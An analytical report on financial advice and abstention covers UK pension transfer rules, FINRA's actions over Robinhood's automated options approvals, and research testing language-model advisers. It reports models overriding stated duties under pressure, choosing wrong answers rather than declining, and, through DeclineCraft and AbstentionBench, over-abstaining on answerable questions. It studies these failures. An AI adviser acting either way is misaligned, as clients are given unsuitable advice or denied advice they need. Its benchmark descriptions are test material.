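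Abridged advice would suit an early AI adviser well. A developer could let it say only "don't" or "I can't tell", and leave any recommendation to buy or transfer to a qualified person. Ordinary software could block all such recommendations far more easily than it could identify the bad ones. But the adviser could still fail by answering "I can't tell" too often. *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020* (Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson, 2025), an evaluation by FCA economists, reports that most people who received abridged advice got an unclear result. Its data do not show how many went on to full advice or what that advice was.

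Clients who received a firm recommendation not to transfer paid an average of £600 to £900, and many paid nothing. At the end of 2021, full advice that recommended staying cost about £4,000.

### What caution costs

The market for full advice has shrunk dramatically since the ban:

| Year to March | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People advised | 58,956 | 36,216 | 9,239 |
| Transfers | 32,452 | 22,434 | 3,981 |
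| Transfer specialists | 3,614 | 2,926 | 1,646 |

The ban caused only part of this. Bridger and colleagues compared firms that had used contingent charging with firms that had not, and estimated that the ban drove out about 129 firms in the year after its announcement and 195 by September 2022. They found no clear effect in some of their other models. The typical firm's insurance premium rose from about £20,000 in March 2019 to £50,000 in September 2022, partly because insurers had noticed the bad advice. Rising interest rates then reduced the lump sums on offer, which probably explains most of the fall after 2022.

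Some clients have complained that they cannot get transfer advice, or about having to take it. Anyone with more than £30,000 in a defined benefit pension needs full advice before transferring, so those who cannot find an adviser have to stay. Clients who get advice may ignore it. A firm that did not give the advice can arrange the transfer, but it must warn the client that she is acting against advice and refuse if she does not understand the consequences. After the ban, just over 12 percent of clients whom advisers told to stay insisted on leaving.

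Nobody knows whether the stricter regime has prevented more bad transfers than good ones. The FCA decided that measuring the suitability of advice again would burden firms too much. Its supervisory reviews suggest unsuitable advice has become less common, but they cover few files and concentrate on risky firms.

Annual transfers fell by about 10,000 between the years ending in March 2020 and March 2022. If the transfers that no longer took place had resembled those in the FCA's market-wide review, a rough estimate is that at least 5,500 would have been suitable and between 1,700 and 4,500 unsuitable. The true outcome was probably better than this estimate, because the rules were meant to stop the worst transfers first, and a client who stays in a guaranteed pension may lose little even when leaving would also have suited her. But the number of transfers would have fallen in much the same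 way if advisers had simply become afraid to recommend them.

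## Robinhood: automated approval of options traders

The steelworkers at least had human advisers who could have questioned their wish to transfer. When the American broker Robinhood began offering options in December 2017, it automated the decision about which customers could trade them. In June 2021 FINRA penalised the firm for how it approved these customers and for other failures.

Some options trades can lose a customer far more than she puts in. Suppose she sells a call, as Kaufman's customers did, but does not own the shares. The call covers 100 shares at a strike price of $50, and she collects a premium of $100. If the share price rises to $90, she has to buy the shares for $9,000 and sell them for $5,000, so she loses $3,900 after counting the premium. Brokers therefore often sort options trading into levels and set stricter conditions for the riskier strategies.

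### A check on access, not advice

Under FINRA's options rule, Rule 2360, a firm may not accept a customer's options order until it has approved her account for options. The firm must use due diligence to learn the essential facts about her, her finances and her investment objectives. A qualified supervisor then approves or rejects the account in writing. FINRA reminded firms in April 2021 that the duty applies whether the firm recommends options or the customer directs the account herself.

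Robinhood's software approved customers who directed their own accounts, so the approval was not a recommendation. The firm had to decide whether options trading was appropriate for a customer, but the customer chose the trades. The woman with the roof repair could have bought the leveraged fund without any check on whether it suited her. She would have needed approval before buying an option, but the approval would not have stopped her from choosing a terrible one.

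A developer can use the same division for an AI agent that carries out users' own orders. Even if the agent recommends nothing, ordinary software can block a user from the riskiest trades until someone has confirmed that she understands them and can bear the losses.

### What the software let through

FINRA found that Robinhood had failed to exercise due diligence from the day it first offered options. It relied on algorithms, known inside the firm as "option account approval bots", with limited oversight from supervisors. The bots often approved customers based on "inconsistent or illogical information". Thousands of the approved customers did not meet Robinhood's own criteria or had warning signs in their accounts.

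When Robinhood's software approved customers who did not meet the firm's criteria, it misapplied the rule, and the firm could have found this fault by testing the software with sample applications. Customers with warning signs may have passed even when the software applied the rule correctly. Catching them required someone to notice that their answers were inconsistent, and Robinhood had people do little of that checking.

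Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $57 million fine, the largest FINRA had ever imposed, and about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. The settlement also covered system outages and misleading information given to customers, and the restitution was for those failures. FINRA did not set a separate fine for the options approvals, so the total is weak evidence of how seriously it took them.

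In a note found after his death, one Robinhood customer wrote that he did not understand how he could have bought securities on margin, because he believed he had never turned margin on. Robinhood had also shown him an inaccurate negative cash balance. Better screening might have kept him from trading options, but no check at approval could have corrected what the firm told him later.

### Passing by changing the answers

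Suppose Owen, a 20-year-old student, applies for a level of options trading that requires three years' experience. He enters "none" and the software refuses him. A minute later he enters "three years" and it approves him. He has learned which answer the software accepts, but nothing more about options.

Applicants can pass a questionnaire with a fixed pass rule by exaggerating, because the software checks only the answers, which they control. Repeated attempts make the problem much worse. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 400 of them are qualified. All 400 pass, along with 60 of the other 600 who exaggerate on their first attempt. About 13 percent of the approved customers are then unqualified. If the 540 refused applicants may try again, and half of them change their answers and pass, the unqualified share rises to 45 percent, even though the questions and pass mark are the same. The firm could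 have flagged all 270 applicants who passed on a later attempt, because it had their first answers.

Regulators also acted against other brokers. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Complaint No E 2021 0030* accused Fidelity of recklessly failing to make a good-faith effort to review options and margin applications. Donachie's *FINRA firms should look out for red flags in options trading applications* says customers in that case "gained" years of experience by applying repeatedly. FINRA fined Fidelity $900,000 over its approvals. In March 2023 FINRA fined Webull $3 million for failing to exercise reasonable diligence while using an automated system and for mishandling customers' complaints.

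Two months after the Robinhood settlement, FINRA began a review of how firms open options accounts. In an update on that review, FINRA (2022) listed questions for firms to consider, several of which concern the difference between a complete application and a believable one. Its examples include a 21-year-old who claims ten years of options trading, a 20-year-old student who claims an income of $300,000, and an applicant who ticks every investment objective on the list. All three have filled in the form. The checks a firm can run differ in what they catch:

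| What the firm checks | What it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every field has an answer | A missing income | The student with $300,000 a year |
| The answers agree with one another | The 21-year-old with ten years of trading | A 21-year-old who falsely claims two years |
| The answers agree with earlier applications | Experience that rises from one year to ten in a month | A false answer that never changes |
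| The answers agree with outside evidence | A claim that account statements contradict | A claim for which no records exist |

Applicants can learn from the second check to lie more plausibly. TD Ameritrade's system approved one customer's sixth application for the highest level of options trading, in which he claimed six to nine years of experience. That was at least possible at his age, so only a comparison with his earlier applications would have shown that something was wrong.

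An odd answer calls for a closer look, but not always a refusal. The student might have inherited a business, and a customer who changes an answer may be correcting a mistake. FINRA therefore asks whether firms compare the rejected and resubmitted applications, review the later ones by hand or make customers wait before they reapply. A waiting period slows trial and error, but unless the firm also compares the applications, a dishonest applicant can still wait and then change the answers. FX News Group's *FINRA fines Fidelity Brokerage for flaws in approving customers to trade options* reports that between February 2021 and April 2022 Fidelity added an automated check of experience against age, limited how often customers could apply, made them certify their answers and tightened its verification of large changes.

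An AI adviser should explain its refusals because its client needs to know the reasons, even though a firm could hide them to keep applicants from learning which answer to change. The adviser can keep the original answer and ask what has changed if the client gives a new one. ESMA treats a profile that changes shortly before a purchase as a warning sign. But if an AI adviser keeps nothing between conversations, a user can start a new one and reapply with no record of the earlier answer.

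### What the later cases add

FINRA's review led to four formal enforcement actions before it ended in August 2025. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Supervisory Failures on Options Approvals* describes a $650,000 settlement with a firm that had made the same basic mistake. Over several years, its software approved hundreds of customers whose claimed experience had grown by more than two years within twelve months. One customer's claims ranged from one year of experience to more than ten.

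Robinhood approved customers for options trading if they passed an options exam or claimed enough years of experience. The exam was harder to fake, since customers had to know the answers or look them up, but anyone willing to exaggerate their experience could skip it. A developer who gives an AI adviser several ways to satisfy a condition should judge how strict the condition is by the easiest one. Even a compulsory exam would test only whether customers understood options, not whether they could afford the losses.

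FINRA also penalised the firm for not recording which customers it refused or when. Customers who failed the criteria saw a pop-up screen or an error message. Without records, nobody could work out how many refused customers were later approved, or whether the software had turned away people who qualified. The firm has since begun to keep such records.

FINRA fined Robinhood's two brokerage companies another $26 million in 2025, but for violations involving anti-money-laundering controls, supervision and disclosure, not the automated approval of options traders.

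### What regulators had told automated advisers

American regulators had warned about contradictory answers before Robinhood offered options. Their warnings were for robo-advisers and other digital advice tools. Robinhood faced much the same difficulty in learning about a client through a form, although it could say that it was not advising anyone. FINRA published its *Report on Digital Investment Advice* in March 2016, and SEC staff guidance on robo-advisers (SEC, 2017) followed in February 2017. Neither created new legal requirements. Both texts appear in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a collection of documents on digital advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis.

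SEC staff had seen robo-advisers recommend portfolios based only on a client's age, income and financial goals. Some questionnaires didn't let clients explain their answers, and at some firms, employees couldn't ask follow-up questions. The guidance suggests that firms consider whether their questions are clear, whether clients need examples, and whether the answers provide enough information for suitable advice. Like ESMA, it suggests that firms handle inconsistent answers by alerting the client or flagging the answers for employees.

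The staff also warned firms not to imply that they use information they ignore, such as details of a client's other accounts. This warning matters for a chatbot placed in front of older portfolio software, because a client may tell the chatbot about her divorce and get a sympathetic reply while the software still picks her portfolio from the same few fields.

The client-facing tools reviewed in FINRA's report had between four and twelve questions, and some firms averaged conflicting answers, which FINRA called a "poor practice". Suppose a client says in one place that she could accept a loss of 5 percent and in another that she could accept 35 percent. The average is 20 percent, a figure she never gave. If 5 percent is her real limit, a 20 percent loss on her $10,000 portfolio costs her $1,500 more than she could accept. Using the more cautious answer is safer, but it may leave her with a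 portfolio she does not want, so the firm should point out the contradiction and ask her more questions.

### Clients who should not invest

FINRA's report raises an earlier question under the heading "Invest, Save or Pay Off Debt?" Suppose a client has $5,000 in cash and owes $5,000 on a credit card at 22 percent interest. If she invests the cash and earns 7 percent, she makes $350 in a year and pays $1,100 in interest. Paying off the card instead would leave her $750 better off, with no risk.

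Software that uses a questionnaire to sort every client into a portfolio cannot recommend against investing, however good the questions are, unless its designers add a "do not invest" result. Most of the firms FINRA reviewed had between five and eight investor profiles, and even the most cautious profile normally leads to some investment.

FINRA considered it an effective practice to tell clients when investing might not be appropriate for them, and it had seen some firms do so. One firm, whose clients had between $5,000 and $100,000 to invest, asked how much income they had left each month after expenses. Another, with richer clients, used their time horizon and risk tolerance to identify people whose profile was too conservative for investing. This method would identify a client who needs her money next spring, but it could miss one with a long horizon, a high risk tolerance and a large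 credit card debt. A third firm urged customers in its published FAQ to keep at least six months' expenses in savings. The advice is sensible, but customers could invest without reading it.

State officials also raised this point. In a September 2017 letter that Morgan Lewis reprints, the New York Attorney General's office asked a firm for information about its robo-adviser, including what controls the firm had to identify people for whom the service might not be appropriate, such as those with little or no savings.

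FINRA also wanted firms to identify clients whose needs were too complicated for a purely digital service, such as those with several accounts and goals. Firms could then refer these clients to a person. For an AI adviser, a referral is a useful form of abstention, as long as somebody is available to take the client on.

### How much the answers mattered

Asking more questions helps only if the answers affect the advice. *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019) summarises a study by Tertilt and Scholz of how early robo-advisers assessed clients' attitudes to risk. The robo-advisers tended to ask fewer questions than human advisers, and many of the questions had no apparent effect on the recommended portfolio. The researchers tested each question separately, in a limited sample, so they could have missed questions that mattered only in combination. The results are also dated, and they describe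 fixed questionnaires, not language models. But an auditor can still use the method, changing one answer at a time to see whether the recommendation changes.

Firms also disagreed about what the answers meant. FINRA's report cites a 2015 comparison by the research firm Cerulli Associates of the portfolios that seven digital advisers would recommend to a 27-year-old saving for retirement. The share in stocks ranged from 51 to 90 percent. If stock prices fell by 40 percent and nothing else changed, a $10,000 portfolio would lose about $2,000 with the lowest share in stocks and $3,600 with the highest. Some of these portfolios must have suited a given client better than others, but she could not have told which from the questionnaire.

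Honest clients can also answer the same question differently depending on the order of the options. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (2026) reports a 2020 survey of about 3,000 experienced American investors. It included a question about how large a loss they could tolerate in a year, with options from 10 to 40 percent. Reversing the options for a randomly chosen group moved roughly one in ten of them to a different answer. The order had no effect on answers to factual questions such as age. In 2025 the researchers ran a randomised trial with 10,000 clients of a Chinese robo-adviser, in which the order of the options changed both the clients' risk scores and their investment decisions.

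An adviser therefore has firmer grounds for declining when it relies on a fact, such as the date the client needs her money, than when it relies on how much risk she says she likes. If she would qualify for a fund when the answer choices are listed in one order but not in the other, the adviser does not yet know her tolerance for loss well enough to recommend the fund.

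## Tests of how language models use a client's information

Early robo-advisers often asked questions that made no difference to the portfolio. Language models can have the same fault, but it is harder to see because a model can mention a client's age, debts and plans in a fluent explanation even when the portfolio it recommends depends almost entirely on one of her answers.

### Which facts change the advice

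In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients and had four OpenAI models invest each client's money. The clients' age, income, savings, debt, investment timeline, risk tolerance and other characteristics varied almost independently, so older clients were no richer on average than younger ones. The models chose from 20 types of product, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and had to assign percentages that added up to 100.

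The researchers fitted a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to the clients and their portfolios to find out which facts mattered. A surrogate might predict the share of a portfolio held in stocks from the client's facts, and it shows how much each fact contributes to the prediction.

Ross and Lo then measured how concentrated that weight was by squaring each fact's share and adding the squares. If four facts carry 25 percent each, the score is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If risk tolerance carries 85 percent and the other three facts carry 5 percent each, the score is 0.73. A score of 1 means a single fact carries all the weight. The score means little if the surrogate predicts the advice badly, so the researchers also report how well it fits.

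GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, scored 0.78 for stocks, and the surrogate fitted its advice well. Ross and Lo report that stated risk tolerance carried 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight across most models, but their detailed results vary more than that range suggests. For stocks, its weight was 88 percent in GPT-4o, 69 percent in GPT-5.4 Nano, 55 percent in GPT-5.4 and 54 percent in GPT-5.4 Mini. For cash and savings, the client's liquid assets carried the most weight in GPT-5.4. The newer models used more of the profile, but risk tolerance still counted for more than all other facts combined in all four models' stock allocations.

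Whether this is a fault is debatable. Ross and Lo say that suitability requires an adviser to consider a client's capacity for risk as well as her willingness to take it. They report that Fieberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of models and considered it broadly appropriate, because portfolio theory also makes the share in stocks depend on attitude to risk. That seems reasonable for a client with ample savings and 30 years to invest, but it would be a serious error for the woman with the roof repair if she described herself as aggressive.

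The experiment cannot show how the models would treat her, because its shortest timeline was one to five years. Averages over 1,000 clients can also hide a fact that matters to only a few. If a model ignored the timeline for most clients but responded correctly to a nine-month deadline, the surrogate would still give the timeline little weight. An auditor therefore also needs test cases in which the client is willing to take a risk she cannot afford.

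Ross and Lo repeated the test but required the models to search the web for interest rates, market performance and economic conditions. In GPT-4o, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82 to 42 percent for cash and savings, but only from 88 to 81 percent for stocks. In GPT-5.4 Mini, the weight of risk tolerance for stocks rose from 54 to 63 percent. Searching spread the money over more products, but in three of the four models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike, probably because a search for interest rates returns much the same results for every client.

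### The same client, asked twice

Heavy reliance on stated risk tolerance matters more because people often state it inconsistently. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. It offered four answers, from substantial risk to none, and 41 percent of people chose a different answer in 2009.

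The researchers gave seven models the real profiles of 800 of these households, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer. Age, education, income, net worth and financial assets were the same both times. Each model had to say what percentage of the client's financial assets should be in stocks.

Changing only the risk answer moved the recommended share in stocks by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. That average includes households that gave the same answer both times. For households that changed their answer, the share moved by 24 to 35 points, which would shift roughly $9,000 to $13,000 into or out of stocks for a household with $37,000 in financial assets.

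Because language models can give different replies to identical prompts, the researchers repeated the same prompts for 200 households as a control. The advice varied by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the client's answer caused nearly all of the swing.

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews and gave some people good reason to change their minds. But Bakshi and colleagues found a similar swing, 11 to 18 points, among 171 people in Basel and Berlin who rated their willingness to take risks twice, about six months apart, with no crisis in between.

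Advice should move somewhat when a client's answer changes. To estimate how much, the researchers treated each answer as a mixture of the client's real attitude and noise. The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly. The other facts in the profile explained 21 percent of the variation in the answers. An adviser who knows those facts should then move only part of the way from the answer they predict towards the answer the client gives:

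(0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

For example, suppose people of a client's age, education and wealth typically choose level 2 on a four-level scale, and she chooses level 3. The best estimate of her attitude is about 2.33. A model that adds 27 points of stocks for each level should recommend only 9 points more for her than it would at level 2.

By this benchmark, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. This ratio depends on how each model would treat an answer it could fully trust, which the researchers estimated by telling the models that the answers were very reliable. Five of the seven models responded about as strongly as they had without that information. The benchmark also assumes that none of the change in answers between 2007 and 2009 was real. If the answers were more reliable than the survey suggests, with a correlation of 0.8, the ratio would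 fall to between 1.1 and 1.5. The swing in advice does not depend on any of these assumptions.

The swing was largest for clients under 40, at 20 points, compared with 10 for those aged 60 and over. Young people changed their answers more often, and the models also limited how much older clients held in stocks, whatever those clients said about risk.

A developer can run this same-client repeat test on an AI adviser without deciding which portfolio is right, and can treat widely varying recommendations as a reason for the adviser to abstain.

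### Three remedies

Bakshi and colleagues tried three ways to make the advice more consistent. They added a note warning the model that answers to the risk question were unreliable, gave it the client's answers to three more questions about investing, or included a clarifying question and the client's reply.

| Remedy | Change in the swing | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warning note | Down 4 to 9 points in six models, 1.4 in the seventh | Clients who refused all risk were told to hold 22% in stocks, not 4% |
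| Three more questions | Down 1.5 to 5.4 points | Advice became more cautious and differed less between clients |
| Clarifying question | From 33.5 points to 1.9 | Little change in advice to clients whose answer had stayed the same |

The rows are not directly comparable because their starting points differ. The researchers tested the note on 200 of the survey households and the extra questions on the people from Basel and Berlin. The swing began so high in the clarifying test because every client's answer moved by one level. The note cut that same swing only to 17.8 points.

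The note made most of the models rely less on the risk answer and more on the client's age, and it moved everyone's portfolio towards the middle. A client with $37,000 who had refused all risk would have held more than $8,000 in stocks instead of about $1,500. Some of these clients may have ticked the wrong box, but the note gave the model no way to tell which. A refusal of all risk should rule out stocks until the client corrects that answer.

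The clarifying test gave the models a client's earlier answer and a different answer from today. In one version, the client said she had misunderstood the statements and her earlier answer still held. In another, she said she had deliberately changed her mind. Without the explanation, the two clients looked identical, and the models followed today's answer for both. With the explanation, the advice moved by 1.9 points for the client who had made a mistake and 36.8 points for the one who had changed her mind. The warning note gave the models no way to tell the clients apart and halved the response to both.

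This is a best case because the researchers wrote both the question and the replies. No model had to notice that the answers differed or decide to ask about the difference. A real client might also reply that she isn't sure. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the benefit came from the information. Ordinary software could trigger the question whenever a client's answers differ.

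### When the model conducts the interview

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could find out for itself what a client wanted. They recruited 64 people at a university and kept the data from 60. Each participant played two investors, using short life stories that implied three investment preferences. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, asked questions until it judged that it had covered the preferences on its list. A human expert, given the same instructions, interviewed a few participants.

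The researchers counted how many of the preferences each interviewer had captured. By their reckoning, guessing would have scored 50 percent.

| Investor the participant played | Human expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks growth, likes healthcare companies | 78% | 78% |
| Cautious, wants regular income | 89% | 82% |
| Takes risks, looks for undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |

The human scores come from very little data. Only three participants per investor spoke to the expert, so 89 percent means 8 preferences out of 9. Still, the model did poorly for the risk-taking investor by any comparison.

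Part of the trouble came from participants who confused growth stocks with value stocks or contradicted themselves. One wanted companies that sell non-essential goods, whose sales rise and fall with the economy, but also wanted to avoid companies that depend on the economy. The model sometimes recorded preferences that participants had never expressed, especially when their answers were hesitant or contradictory. Takayanagi and colleagues suggest adding a way to detect contradictions.

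In the second stage, the participants discussed four stocks with the model and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The average correlation was 0.11 when the model had no information about the client and 0.31 when it had the profile from the interview. With the profile, the average was 0.48 where the interview had captured most of the client's preferences and −0.23 where it had not, which means that participants in the latter cases tended to prefer the less suitable stocks.

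A failed interview may therefore be worse than no interview. But the researchers did not choose at random which interviews failed, and a participant who was confused during the interview might have ranked the stocks badly with any adviser. When an interview failed to uncover a preference, the profile recorded that the information was missing, but the discussion of stocks went ahead because the experiment had no rule for stopping it.

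The participants mostly did not notice the difference. They rated whether the adviser understood their needs on a seven-point scale, giving 5.76 to the model that had no information about them and 5.72 to the one that had their profile. In a separate comparison, they were more willing to keep using a cheerful, outgoing version of the model than a careful one, although their rankings were closer to the expert's when they used the careful one. The British Steel members had trusted their advisers in much the same way.

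A current model would probably interview people better than Llama 3.1 8B did. It is less clear that users have become better at recognising bad advice. The participants were also playing roles with no money at stake, and might have been more careful with their own savings.

### Comparisons with human advisers

Human advisers may be steadier partly because they pay less attention to what clients tell them. Bakshi and colleagues cite two studies on this point. Rumpf and colleagues found that a language model's advice responded to declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as advice from professionals and lay people. Foerster and colleagues found that human advisers often recommended similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. An adviser who gave everyone the same portfolio would pass the repeat test, so an auditor should also check that advice differs between clients whose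 needs differ.

Advice also depends on what clients choose to reveal. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice, including whatever they thought a model would need to know. The researchers then simulated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's replies throughout their lives. Most would have followed standard economic advice more closely than they actually did. In the simulation, almost everyone had saved more than $10,000 by age 30, and people held diversified funds instead of individual stocks or cryptocurrency.

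This counts in the models' favour, because many users would otherwise get no advice at all. But men were advised to hold more in stocks than women were. Choukhmane and colleagues attached male and female labels to identical requests and found that the label accounted for about a third of the difference. The rest came from differences in what men and women had written. Asking every client for the same facts might reduce that part, but it would not remove the effect of the label.

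Clients may tell an AI adviser things they would hide from a human one, such as gambling debts. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research in which people consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones. The researchers also argue that a client may hide an embarrassing mistake from a knowledgeable person for fear of being judged.

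### Correcting the portfolio afterwards

A developer can also let the model draft a portfolio and have ordinary software check it. In *BiasMix-Finance* by Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), three models built portfolios from 16 exchange-traded funds for conservative, moderate and aggressive clients. Each type of client had numerical limits on volatility, fees, concentration, and the share in any one fund or sector. The prompts pushed the models towards common mistakes, for example by expressing a strong preference for a technology fund.

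Between 48 and 86 percent of first drafts broke at least one limit, depending on the model and the prompting method, and every draft for conservative clients did. The software then changed the portfolio percentages in each failed draft as little as possible to meet all the limits. After that, no portfolio broke a limit.

A portfolio can meet the limits and still be unsuitable, and for some clients the correction could make it worse. One model put a conservative client's entire portfolio into a broad bond fund. This broke the concentration limit, which caps the sum of the squared portfolio weights at 0.12. Only three of the 16 funds hold bonds, so a portfolio within this limit can hold at most about 56 percent in bonds, split equally among the three. The software therefore had to move at least about 44 percent of the client's money into stock and gold funds. The volatility limit restrains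 overall risk, but none of the 16 funds is a cash fund, so the woman with the roof repair would have had no good choice.

The software also takes the client's type as given. If an interview wrongly labels a cautious client as aggressive, the portfolio only has to meet the limits for aggressive clients. If any portfolio meets the limits, the software returns one rather than recommending nothing. A developer could change that by having it stop when the draft needs a very large correction. Kukreja and colleagues suggest showing users the size of the correction as a measure of how much the limits changed the model's draft, but they do not use it to decide whether to withhold the advice.

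### Tests that require an answer

A test that requires an allocation cannot show whether a model would have declined to give one. In Ross and Lo's experiment, a model could put everything into a savings account, and in the repeat test it could recommend 0 percent in stocks. Either answer would be right for a client if anything riskier was unsuitable. But neither format let a model reply that it knew too little and ask, for example, when the client needs the money, because even 0 percent is a recommendation to hold no stocks.

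The profiles in the repeat test did not state the client's investment goal, time horizon or need for ready cash, which an American broker would normally need to know. Without these facts, a careful human adviser would probably have declined to recommend any percentage. The models gave one almost every time, and only four of the 77,014 replies across all the experiments in the study were unreadable. The prompt told the models to reply only with a number in a set format, so their answers are not evidence of recklessness. They might have asked about the missing facts in an ordinary conversation.

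Two newer studies give models more freedom. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) gave three models roles such as tutor and financial adviser, each with written principles. Simulated users then put pressure on those principles in eight-turn conversations. The models failed mostly when their role required them to withhold help that the user wanted, such as a complete solution or a quick recommendation. As a financial adviser, the open model Qwen3-32B often breached its fiduciary duty.

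Ghate and colleagues suggest that a written principle is most likely to fail when it conflicts with a tendency from training, such as helpfulness. That would make a duty to abstain especially likely to fail. However, they designed the users to cause trouble, so the failure rates do not measure how often an adviser would give in to ordinary clients.

*SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested advisers that could recommend an investment, explain a risk, ask for clarification or suggest waiting. Simulated investors, calibrated to the behaviour of 7,199 real users, went through the same years of Chinese fund prices with and without each adviser. An adviser that broke any compliance rule received a total score of zero. Advisers that gave accurate, personalised answers did not produce proportionally better results for their clients.

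An adviser could still lose points in this test for correctly abstaining, because the total score includes business value as well as the investor's results. A simulated investor who was told to wait might also do badly only because the market then rose. A test of the decision to wait needs cases where the researchers have decided in advance that the adviser should recommend nothing.

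## Tests of whether models and agents decline when they should

The simplest way to build such a case is to take a multiple-choice question and delete the right answer. Kim and Jung did this in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (October 2026), using mathematics questions that normally have ten options. A model could choose one of the nine remaining options or reply "ABSTAIN". Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong answer lost 1 point and abstaining scored 0. Abstaining always scored best because every remaining option was wrong.

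In 2025, Góral and colleagues used an earlier form of the test to see whether models could recognise that all the listed options were wrong. Many of the models chose one anyway. Kim and Jung added the penalty and a way to distinguish a failure to abstain from ignorance.

Deleting the official answer from a question can leave another right answer in the list. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The official answer was 1:04, but the list also contained 15:60, which is the same ratio. Kim and Jung dropped 119 of the 1,237 questions because the official answer looked mistaken or another option might also be right.

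All nine models sometimes chose a wrong option on the remaining 1,118 questions. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash did so least often, on 9.9 percent of them, and OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano most often, on 52.2 percent. The rate was 11.6 percent for GPT-5 and 20.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Labs have released stronger models since, and the GPT-5 models ran on a low reasoning setting, so current models may do better.

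A model that cannot solve a question cannot detect that the right answer is missing, so its wrong choice may show only that it is bad at mathematics. Kim and Jung therefore also scored each model on only the questions it had answered correctly in all three attempts with the full list of options. Claude Sonnet 5 had 1,051 such questions, and it still chose a wrong option 19.4 percent of the time once the right one was removed. For GPT-4.1 nano the figure was 45.5 percent. When they do this, the models resemble an adviser who can identify the right product but recommends the next best one because the firm doesn't sell it.

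Two replies from GPT-5 mini show how this happens. When asked for the sum of an infinite series, the model correctly calculated about 1.582, found that 1.581 was no longer among the choices, and chose 1.618 as the closest. Another problem was to find how many points a network needs before it must contain either three points that are all connected to each other or two that are not connected. The model worked out the answer, 3, and noted that it was not among the choices. It then cited a related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that "the intended answer must be 6".

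A model that chooses the closest number makes the same mistake as an adviser who sells the annuity because it ranks first. A model that switches to a different problem is more like the brokers who rewrote a client's form until the product fitted.

### An instruction works better than a penalty

Kim and Jung tried three ways of telling models that they could abstain. One prompt gave only the scoring rule, another added that the model should abstain if it was unsure, and another that it should abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table gives the share of wrong choices on questions each model had reliably solved:

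| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

When Kim and Jung raised the penalty from half a point to 2 points, no model's rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The scoring rule may explain this. With 4 points for a right answer and a 1-point penalty for a wrong one, a guess is worthwhile if its chance of being right exceeds one in five. A 2-point penalty raises that threshold to one in three. But if a model assumes that one of the options is right and finds one much more plausible than the rest, its estimated chance of being right will exceed both thresholds. The explicit instruction tells it not to make that assumption. Telling a model to abstain when unsure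 may not solve the problem either, because a model that has just calculated 1.582 will be confident in its answer.

However, Kim and Jung varied the penalty only in prompts that already contained the explicit instruction. A larger penalty might have more effect without that instruction.

For someone writing a model's instructions, this experiment favours Article 54's explicit ban over the implied duty in the American rules.

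The results also support letting the model work through the problem before it answers. When the prompt forbade any explanation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's wrong choices rose from 16.2 to 81.6 percent and GPT-4.1 mini's from 31.0 to 58.4 percent. Both models also became much worse at the ordinary questions, so part of the increase came from mathematical errors. GPT-5 mini hardly changed.

### The cost of teaching a model to abstain

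Training can also change how often a model abstains. In June 2025, *AbstentionBench* reported that training models to reason reduced their abstention by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained on most. Other researchers have trained models to abstain more often, with mixed results.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on questions that included "none of the above" as an option, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Where "none of the above" was right, the model answered 57.7 percent of questions correctly, compared with 28.5 percent for a version trained without such questions. Where "none of the above" was wrong, it scored 54.7 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for the other version.

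*DeclineCraft* (October 2026) tested a model trained to answer only from documents it had retrieved and to abstain otherwise. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 57.9 percent before the training to 24.5 percent after, largely because it abstained on questions that other models got right. When it did answer, it was about as accurate as before. The training made it answer less often without making it much better at telling which questions it could answer.

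A firm that tested this model only on unanswerable questions would see an improvement. A model that always replied "ABSTAIN" would get a perfect score on Kim and Jung's shortened lists. As an adviser, it would never recommend an unsuitable bond, but it would also fail to recommend a deposit account to a client who needs one.

### Testing in pairs

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated settings, where the agents use tools to do things like book travel, manage files and send money. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for a single change to the request, the tools or the data that makes it wrong to go ahead, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

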